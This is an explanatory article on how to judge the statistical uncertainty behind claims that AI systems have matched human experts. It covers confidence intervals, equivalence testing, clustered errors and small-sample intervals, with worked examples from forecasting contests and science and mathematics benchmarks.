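# Statistical uncertainty in claims that AI has matched human experts

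## What a claim of expert parity rests on

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a forecasting test. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

A parity claim states that an AI system performs as well as human experts on some kind of task. Developers, research groups and journalists make such claims about science exams, accounting, reading comprehension and much else. Nearly all of these claims rest on a limited number of questions and people, and the figures would have been somewhat different with other questions or other people. The statistical uncertainty in a parity claim is how much the figures would vary in this way, and statisticians have standard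 methods for estimating it. Whether the test resembles real work is a separate matter, since a test can measure the wrong skill very precisely.

### The parts of a claim

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 was the first model to surpass experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

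The claim starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. This one is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions by the count in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The system's score depends on how answers are counted. o1 got 77.3% right when OpenAI counted single answers, and 78.0% when the model answered each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer. The human baseline is the experts' score together with the way the testers obtained it. OpenAI recruited its own experts, who scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. "Surpassed" is a comparison of the two scores, and "first" adds a rank, a place in an ordering of systems. The public mostly sees such orderings as leaderboards, tables that list systems by score.

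Whether a model has matched experts can depend on which experts set the baseline and the conditions they worked under. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the expert score on GPQA Diamond as 81.2%, from a different group of experts. By that baseline, o1 never passed the experts, and the first model to do so was OpenAI's later o3, with 87.7%. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, Stanford HAI reports 57.7% for the best model and 53.7% for human experts, who worked under a 15-minute limit. With another half hour, the experts might well have closed that four-point gap.

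### Samples, standard errors and intervals

Those 198 science questions matter because they stand in for all the questions of that kind that the testers could have written. Statisticians call the larger set the population and the questions in the test a sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes benchmark items this way, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives formulas for AI testing from the same idea. The experts, too, are a sample of all people with comparable training.

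A score on a sample is an estimate of the score on the population, and its standard error is the typical distance between the two. For a test with right and wrong answers the formula is short:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The formula scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a system that gets a share p right in the long run, the variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts the result back to the units of the score. For o1, 0.78 times 0.22 is 0.1716; dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

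The confidence interval is calculated from the standard error. If testers drew many samples of questions, the scores would form a bell-shaped curve around the true value, and about 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above, which for o1 is 72.2% to 83.8%. OpenAI's expert figure of just under 70% lies below this range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain o1's lead over it. The 81.2% in the AI Index lies inside the range, so 198 questions are too few to tell whether o1's true score is above or below that baseline.

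The same arithmetic applies to the human scores, which often come from far fewer questions than the AI scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which AI systems had outscored people. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The AI systems answered every question, and the top five scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. The formula gives the human score a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from 82.9% to 95.1%, which contains all five AI scores.

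The "95%" describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time over many repetitions. Any single interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how readers interpret statistics, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The formula also assumes that the testers drew their questions at random, but in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% of developers had randomly sampled even part of their questions. When a developer instead uses whatever questions are available, the interval still accounts for chance variation in which questions were picked, but not for bias in the collection.

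Many claims come with a p-value instead of an interval. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference between the two parties (the null hypothesis). By convention, a result with a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the leading system on ForecastBench. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap of that size or more, in that direction, about four times in ten. Such data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

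People often misread a p-value of 0.41 as a 41% chance that the AI and the experts are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misreadings of these measures. A small p-value also doesn't make a difference important. With enough test questions, a lead of half a point becomes statistically significant, and the American Statistical Association warned in 2016 against confusing significance with practical importance. A confidence interval is harder to misread in this way because it shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it.

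### An invented example

Published claims seldom include every figure needed for a full check, so the following example is invented, with numbers close to those of GPQA Diamond in 2024. Ten experts and twenty AI models all answer the same 200 questions.

| | Number tested | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 70% | 8 points |
| AI models | 20 | 68% | 4 points |

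The standard deviation is how far one expert or model typically is from the group's average. An expert score of 62% or 78% would not be unusual. The best of the twenty models scores 76%.

A naive reading compares the experts' 70% with the confidence interval for the best model's score. The model answered 152 of the 200 questions correctly (76%), so its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200), about 3.0 points, and its 95% interval runs from 70.1% to 81.9%. The experts' score falls just below this interval, so a journalist could write "AI beats human experts" and cite the interval in support.

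Even this would be more careful than common practice. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, though 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Miller describes an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. The AI Index converts scores into percentages of the human baseline in its summary chart, where the invented model would appear at 109% with no margin of error shown.

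With one more wrong answer, the model would have scored 75.5% and the interval would have started at 69.5%, which would no longer have supported the headline. The p-value also depends on a small choice. Dividing the six-point lead by the model's own standard error gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047, which counts as significant. But a p-value assumes that the model's true score is 70%, and using 70% in the standard error formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a p-value of 0.064, which is not significant. Both calculations are reasonable, so the evidence is thin if the headline depends on which one the analyst chooses.

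The naive reading also treats the experts' 70% as exact, although it comes from ten people whose scores varied considerably. And it leaves out the fact that the 76% belongs to a model picked from twenty for having the highest score.

Sampling error matters most when AI is first overtaking experts, which is also when headlines about parity appear. It matters much less once the gap is large. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with hired experts. Twelve licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four bookkeeping tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts. The accountants' scores on the tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, so their average is imprecise, but no plausible error in it would close the 63-point gap. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond those four tasks, however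 many attempts the model made. Barton notes that they called for close attention to detail and left out the rest of the job, such as dealing with clients. The gap has also grown large on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, far above either expert baseline, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

### Leaderboards and league tables

The closest precedent is the published tables that rank schools by exam results and hospitals by patient outcomes. They are structured like AI leaderboards. Many institutions each get a score based on a limited number of pupils or patients, the tables rank them by score, and readers look at who is on top. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) sets out the statistical problems with such rankings.

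In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter compared the live birth rates of 52 British fertility clinics over a year. The differences between clinics were substantial and statistically significant, but each clinic's rank remained very uncertain. The data could show that some clinics were better than others without showing which was fifth and which was fifteenth. Rankings of AI models have much the same problem. On Arena, where people vote between the answers of two AI models, the top fifteen models in early 2026 were within about 46 rating points of one another, and Stanford HAI notes that many of their confidence intervals overlapped.

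AI testers have one advantage over hospital statisticians, because the models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. Some hospitals treat much sicker patients than others, and a fair table of hospitals has to adjust for that.

### Claims that AI has not caught up

A claim that AI still trails human experts needs the same scrutiny. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams, the best model in February 2026 scored 88.2%, and the best human expert scored 88.6%. This gap is too small to show that AI remained below the human level. By the formula above, the test would need about 25,000 questions before the interval around 88.2% excluded 88.6%, even if the human figure were exact.

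Forecasting offers a longer record. Before the July 2026 announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) that superforecasters still outperformed the leading models by a modest gap. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the results of quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI bots on a different platform, Metaculus. In the third quarter of 2024, the professionals led by 11.3 points on the contest's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 21.8 and a p-value of 0.036. In the fourth quarter, they led by 8.9 points, with an interval from 1 point behind to 18.8 ahead and a p-value of 0.079.

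The fourth quarter alone does not establish whether the bots were behind or had caught up. The professionals' lead went from statistically significant to insignificant, but it shrank by only 2.4 points. Each quarter's figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the change between them has a standard error of about 7, and a shift of 2.4 could easily be due to chance. In the next two quarters the professionals led by 17.7 and then 20.0 points, with intervals well above zero.

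## Deciding what "matched" means

At the end of 2024, Metaculus' professional forecasters led the bots, but not by a statistically significant margin. A journalist who read "no significant difference" as "no difference" could have reported that the bots had matched the professionals. The professionals' two largest wins came soon after.

"Matched" can mean four different claims, and each needs different evidence. In the table below, the difference is the AI system's score minus the experts' score, so a negative number means the AI is behind. The equivalence margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Testers should set it before they see the data.

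| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | The data are compatible with equal performance | The 95% interval for the difference includes zero |
| Non-inferiority | The AI is not worse by more than the margin | The lower end of the 90% interval is above minus the margin |
| Equivalence | Neither side is ahead by more than the margin | The whole 90% interval lies between minus and plus the margin |
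| Superiority | The AI is better | The lower end of the 95% interval is above zero |

An AI system can be statistically significantly worse than the experts and still equivalent to them. Suppose the equivalence margin is 3 points and the AI trails by 1 point on a very large test, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.4. The AI is almost certainly behind, because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval is within the margin, so the gap is too small to matter.

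Writers on AI forecasting often confuse finding no significant difference between AI and humans with showing that they are equal, or that AI is better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described a Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions in which humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Alexander concluded that humans and AIs were in a "statistical dead heat" because luck plays a large part in such contests. But if luck makes it doubtful that the humans were better, it makes it equally doubtful that the two sides were level. By November, Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, which combines claims of equivalence and superiority. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains the parity announced on ForecastBench as being "statistically indistinguishable", which on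 its own means only that no significant difference was found.

### Why a missing difference is not equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because the test was too small to detect it. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If one treatment really had been better by an amount that doctors care about, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the usual 5% level produces a significant result just as often when there is no difference, so the trial was almost useless for distinguishing the two cases. Its investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20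 percentage points.

Repeating the mistake over many small studies can hide a large benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but an overview of the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Because of the non-significant results, doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value.

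The same thing can happen with an AI benchmark. Suppose that experts score exactly 70% on some kind of question and that a model's true score is 60%. On a 20-question test, the standard error at 70% is about 10 points, so the model's score is significantly below the experts' only if it gets nine or fewer right. That happens only about 13% of the time. The other 87% of the time, the tester could report that the model showed no significant difference from experts. With 500 questions, the test would almost always detect the ten-point deficit. If "no significant difference" counts as parity, a developer who wants to announce parity has a better chance with a smaller test.

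### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators had to solve this problem for generic medicines. A manufacturer has to show that its copy reaches the bloodstream to about the same extent as the original, and a small, noisy study shouldn't make that easier. Regulators therefore reversed the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the products differ by at least the margin, and the manufacturer needs data that reject it.

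Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the method while working at the US Food and Drug Administration. Let d be the observed difference, m the margin and SE the standard error of the difference. The analyst calculates two quantities:

t(low) = (d + m) / SE

t(high) = (m − d) / SE

A large t(low) is evidence against the AI being worse by m or more, and a large t(high) is evidence against it being better by m or more. If both exceed a cut-off, the analyst concludes that the true difference lies inside the margin. For tests at the 5% level, the cut-off is 1.645 in very large samples and about 1.66 with 100 questions.

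Rearranging the two conditions gives the rule in the table. t(low) exceeds 1.66 exactly when d − 1.66 × SE is above −m, and t(high) exceeds it exactly when d + 1.66 × SE is below m. Those are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so both tests succeed when the whole interval lies inside the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* points out that the interval and the pair of tests give the same decision. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot be both too low and too high.

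Non-inferiority requires only the lower-bound test, t(low). Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes such one-sided tests as setting the other bound to infinity. This is the natural test for most parity claims, because nobody would object if the AI were much better than the experts. An analyst can reduce the chance of a false "not worse" finding to 2.5% by using the lower end of the 95% interval.

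Before this method became standard, analysts commonly accepted equivalence if a test found no significant difference and the study had at least an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this rule can fail a study for being more precise. In one example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. A study with a standard error of 6 passes, but one with a standard error of 2 fails because it is precise enough to show that the difference is not zero. The two one-sided tests reverse both results. With samples this small, the cut-off is 1.81. The smaller of the two quantities is 10/6, or 1.67, for the imprecise study, which fails, and 10/2, or 5, for the precise one, which passes.

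A failure to show equivalence is not evidence of a difference. Schuirmann notes that further studies of the same products could still show that they are equivalent. Often the data support neither conclusion.

### Choosing the margin

The result depends heavily on the margin, which statistics cannot determine. Schuirmann says it should be chosen by experts in medicine and pharmacy, "not by the statistician!" *baymedr*, a paper on software for such designs, adds regulators' guidelines as another source.

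The best justification is evidence that people care about a difference of that size. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so they would hardly notice a smaller treatment effect. AI benchmarks seldom have such direct evidence. A tester could ask how large a drop in accuracy would change a client's decision, or how much one qualified expert usually differs from another. If replacing one expert with a colleague typically moves the score by four points, a two-point gap between the AI and the experts is hard to call important.

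Fixing the margin in advance matters because any result supports "not worse" if the margin is wide enough. An analyst who chooses a margin of 5 points after seeing an interval that ends at −4.3 has not tested the claim.

### Metaculus' professionals and bots

Metaculus' contests between professional forecasters and bots suit these methods well because both sides forecast the same questions and Metaculus publishes the size of the gap. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast, mostly by taking the median, and did the same for ten leading bots. It chose those bots by their scores on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions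 could not affect which bots were chosen.

The two teams then received a head-to-head score on each question. For a yes-or-no question the Metaculus formula amounts to

score = 100 × ln( bot team's probability / professionals' probability )

where both probabilities are those that the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 57%, the score is −5.1. A margin of 5 points therefore treats 57% and 60% as near enough the same, and a margin of 3 points does so for about 58% and 60%.

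A margin can also be compared with the speed of progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that new models improve bots' scores by about 0.9 points a month on a closely related scale. At that rate, a deficit of 5 points is between five and six months of progress, and 3 points is a little over three months. Another comparison is the spread among the professionals, whose individual averages in spring 2026 spanned almost 7 points, though part of that spread was luck. Metaculus tested only for a difference, so both margins here are illustrations. A real claim would need a margin chosen beforehand.

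The bot team's average in spring 2026 was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Dividing half the interval's width, 3.62, by 1.98 (the multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions) gives a standard error of 1.82. The multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.66, so that interval is −1.25 ± 1.66 × 1.82, or −4.3 to 1.8.

With a margin of 5 points, t(low) is (−1.25 + 5) / 1.82, or 2.06, which is above the cut-off and has a p-value of 0.02. The data therefore support the claim that the bots were not worse by more than 5 points. They also support equivalence, because the upper end of the interval is inside the margin too. With a margin of 3 points, t(low) falls to 0.96 and the p-value rises to 0.17, so the same 99 questions no longer support the claim and leave parity open.

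The original test for a difference gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247. That figure does not indicate how large a gap would matter, and Metaculus warned that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the bots scored −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Many readers would take this as stronger evidence of parity than the spring result, because the gap is smaller and the p-value is close to 1.

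The p-value makes it possible to check. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 corresponds to a result about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.26 / 0.082, or about 3.2. Wilson's comparison between the seasons gives a second estimate. The bots improved by 0.99 points, with a p-value of 0.784. That is 0.27 standard errors, so the standard error of the change is 3.6. If the two seasons are independent, the summer standard error is √(3.6² − 1.8²), or 3.1. The two estimates agree to within rounding.

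With a standard error of 3.15, the 90% interval for the summer runs from about −5.5 to 5.0. The lower end is outside a margin of 5, and the p-value for "not worse by more than 5 points" is 0.07, compared with 0.02 in the spring. The summer estimate is closer to zero but is weaker evidence of parity because it is much less precise. Even an observed difference of exactly zero wouldn't have shown equivalence within 5 points, because the interval would have extended 5.2 points (1.66 × 3.15) on either side. Schuirmann describes the general limit, a standard error above which no observed difference is small enough to show equivalence.

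The table lists all six contests. Its last column shows the distance from zero to the lower end of the 90% interval, which is the smallest margin for which the result supports "not worse". The summer interval is calculated from the p-values.

| Contest | Bots' score | 95% interval | Smallest margin for "not worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 20 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 17 |
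| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 27 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 4.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 5.5 |

Three of these contests ended without a significant difference at the usual 95% level, but some are much stronger evidence of parity than others. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots could have been 17 points behind, which corresponds to giving about 51% to an outcome the professionals gave 60%. The margins in 2026 were much smaller, at 4.3 and 5.5 points.

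The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is also far too large to be due to chance. The score rose by 18.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. Metaculus had found no clear trend over the four earlier contests.

Precision improved because the scores became less spread out. The number of questions barely changed, from 93 in the second quarter of 2025 to 99 in spring 2026. But the standard deviation for a single question, which is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of questions, fell from about 42 points to 18. The teams had begun to give similar forecasts, so each question added less noise to the average. The number of questions needed for a given margin therefore depends on how much the two sides disagree.

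Combining the two 2026 contests gives a more precise estimate of the gap than either alone. Their precision-weighted average is −1.0, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. This assumes the gap was constant over the two seasons, although the questions and the bots changed. The combined interval still extends beyond a margin of 3 points, but it now falls comfortably within a margin of 5.

### How the scoring rule can decide the result

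An average difference near zero can hide opposite results on different kinds of question. In spring 2026 the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric ones. The samples are small, and Metaculus advises against giving these figures much weight. Still, if bots match humans on average only because they do better on numeric questions, that average is of little use to a client who only needs yes-or-no forecasts.

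Counting wins gives yet another result. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. The formula for a share of right and wrong answers gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 73%, which excludes an even split, so the professionals were significantly better by this count. The average score difference was close to zero only because many of the bots' wins were larger. Both measures are valid. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, which suits a user for whom one large error would do serious harm, while the count of wins shows who is usually closer.

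How ties are counted can change a result even more. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, graders compare the AI system's work with one professional's work on the same task. The headline figure adds together the AI's wins and ties. OpenAI reported no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

A score of 50% on such a test is below parity, because equal performance gives a score of 50% plus half the share of ties. For example, if two professionals are equally good and graders call 20% of their comparisons a tie, each wins 40% and so "wins or ties" 60% of the time.

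The way ties are counted can change the headline result. Suppose an AI system wins 40% of 200 comparisons with professionals, ties 15% and loses 45%. Its developer can report that it matched or beat professionals on 55% of tasks, but the professionals could just as fairly report that they matched or beat the AI on 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side removes the contradiction, giving the AI 47.5% (40 + 7.5) and the professionals 52.5%.

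The standard error needs a small change, because a comparison can now score 1, ½ or 0. The variance of one comparison is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score:

0.40 × 1² + 0.15 × 0.5² − 0.475² = 0.212

Dividing the variance by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 90% interval runs from 42.1% to 52.9%. Parity is 50%, so with a margin of 5 points, showing that the AI is not much worse than professionals would require a lower end above 45%. The result reported as "matched or beat professionals on 55% of tasks" does not meet that standard.

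Imprecise grading also raises the headline figure. If hurried graders called half of the comparisons ties, and the AI won 20% and lost 30%, its wins and ties would total 70% even though it lost more often than it won. The graders' failure to see a difference would count in the AI's favour, much as a small sample does when a tester reports "no significant difference" as a match.

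## The uncertainty in the AI system's score

Most of the intervals so far came from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which accounts for chance in the choice of questions. An AI system's score can also be off because many of the questions are variations on one another, because the system's answers vary from run to run, because the prompt or tools didn't suit it, or because the graders made mistakes. Small changes to the formula can account for related questions and repeated runs, but the set-up and grading need separate checks.

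### The choice of questions

The choice of questions matters less when the AI and the expert answer the same ones. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that error cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. If dᵢ is the AI's score on question i minus the expert's, and d̄ is the average of these differences, then

paired standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

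Suppose one expert scored 70% on the same 200 questions on which the invented model scored 76%. Both got the same 128 questions right and the same 36 wrong, only the model got another 24 right, and only the expert got the other 12 right. The model's score minus the expert's is 1 on 24 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the rest, so the average difference is 12/200, or 6 percentage points. The variance of the difference is 36/200 − 0.06², or 0.176. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 11.8 points.

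A reader who knows only the two percentages has to combine their separate standard errors, √(3.0² + 3.2²), which gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the difference and an interval from −2.7 to 14.7. This interval includes zero, unlike the paired one, although the scores are the same. Pairing helps here because the model and the expert mostly struggled with the same questions, and it would not have helped if their mistakes had been unrelated.

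Metaculus' head-to-head scores in the previous section were already paired. For most other claims, a reader can't do this calculation without results for each question. Miller encourages developers to publish paired differences and their standard errors. The interval also applies only to this one expert.

### Related questions

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include several versions of one problem. A model that misreads a passage will probably get most of the questions about it wrong, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones, but the usual formula treats them the same.

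Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and that term is large when the model tends to get both right or both wrong. There is an equivalent calculation that is easier to do by hand. For each group g, count how many more questions the model got right than its overall average would predict, and call this D_g. Then

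clustered standard error = √( Σ D_g² ) / n

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and gets 70 right: all five on ten of the passages and two on each of the other ten. Its average is 3.5 right per passage, so D_g is 1.5 for the first ten passages and −1.5 for the others. The 20 squares add up to 45, so the standard error is √45 / 100, or 6.7 percentage points. The usual formula gives 4.6 points, which is too small by almost a third.

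The correction can be much larger on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the usual formula gave 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the usual one.

Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

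design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. In the example, the variance rises by a factor of 2.14, so ρ is 0.29 and the 100 questions give about as much precision as 47 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, each from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the usual 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Here ρ was about 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

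With few groups, even methods that allow for grouping produce intervals that are too narrow. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a method similar to the clustered standard error, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When 40 programming tasks all came from one software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because a single group provides no information about how groups differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the usual interval to match worked much better, and those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the grouped mathematics problems.

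### Variation between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it answers each question once, the usual formula already includes this variation. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Differences in difficulty contribute 1/12 to the variance of one answer, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. The total is 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for a score of 50%.

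Averaging K answers to each question divides the 1/6 by K but does not change the 1/12. Averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs also make it easy to miscalculate the standard error. A tester who asks 200 such questions 64 times each has 12,800 answers, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points. The correct method is to average the 64 answers to each question and use the spread of the 200 averages, which gives 2.1 points. If a tester runs the whole test five times and reports the spread of the five totals, that spread measures only the model's randomness and omits the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

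Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, it makes every answer predictable but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than with one random answer per question.

### Prompts and tools

The usual interval treats the prompt, the time limit and the tools as fixed. To measure their effect, testers have to run the same questions with different set-ups.

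First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems in mathematics, did something close to this in October 2026. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly and inside harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. On the same ten problems, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, the harness ProofCouncil solved nine, and the harness MerLean solved four. Both harnesses also used other models. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page lists the base models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores.

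With only ten problems, even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is strongest if ProofCouncil solved every problem that MerLean solved and five more. Even then, the p-value would be about 0.06, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. Still, a statement that "the model solves 70% of such problems" depends on the choice of set-up, which its interval doesn't account for. The set-ups also differed in cost, which First Proof (2026) put at $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone and $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

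### Errors in grading

Random grading errors that balance out add to the spread in scores between questions, so the usual interval allows for them. A lenient grader, however, shifts the whole interval upward. If a model's true score is 70% and the grader marks one in five wrong answers as correct, the observed score will average 76% (70 + 0.2 × 30), however many questions the test has. Mistakes in the answer key can also shift the score, though these are mainly errors by the experts who wrote it.

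Testers can estimate the shift by giving a sample of answers to a second, stricter set of graders. *QEDBench* (2026) did this for AI models that grade university-level proofs, and found that some gave average scores up to 0.18 higher than human experts did. Developers can also be too generous when they judge their own model's proofs. After First Proof's first batch of problems in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) initially thought its model's proof for the second problem was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong.

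### Small tests

Expert-level questions are expensive to write and grade, so the tests behind claims that AI has matched experts are often small. The usual confidence interval is a poor approximation for small tests because it relies on the normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies only for large numbers of independent results.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of models whose true scores they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. On very small tests, the usual interval can give absurd results. If a model gets ten out of ten, its estimated standard error is zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%.

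The trouble is that the usual interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, which on a small test may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, calculates it from each possible true score instead. It keeps every true score for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

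For six right out of ten, this is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31% to 83%.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about how likely each possible true score is and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues assume that every score from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the probabilities of the possible true scores follow a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true score, given the starting assumption.

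| Right out of 10 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 39% to 89% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones, even when the models were much better or worse than the starting assumption implied. This bears on the common objection that the assumption is arbitrary. For a single score on independent questions, the Wilson interval works about as well and needs no such assumption. When questions are grouped, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test size Bowyer and colleagues tried.

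### The First Proof test of June 2026

The best AI system solved six of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch, the first that First Proof graded formally. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, wrote that the AI models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. The score alone is weak support for that headline. Its interval runs from 31% to 83%, so the best system's true success rate on such problems could be a third or more than four fifths.

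The interval excludes 100%, and the human contributors had solved all ten problems, but only because Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked mathematicians for problems they had already solved and not yet published. No comparison group of mathematicians tried all ten. The contributors worked in their own fields and took from a few hours to several months per problem, while each AI system had 24 hours for the whole set. If other mathematicians working under the same conditions as the AI systems had averaged 50%, or 80%, ten problems would have been too few to show whether the best AI was better or worse.

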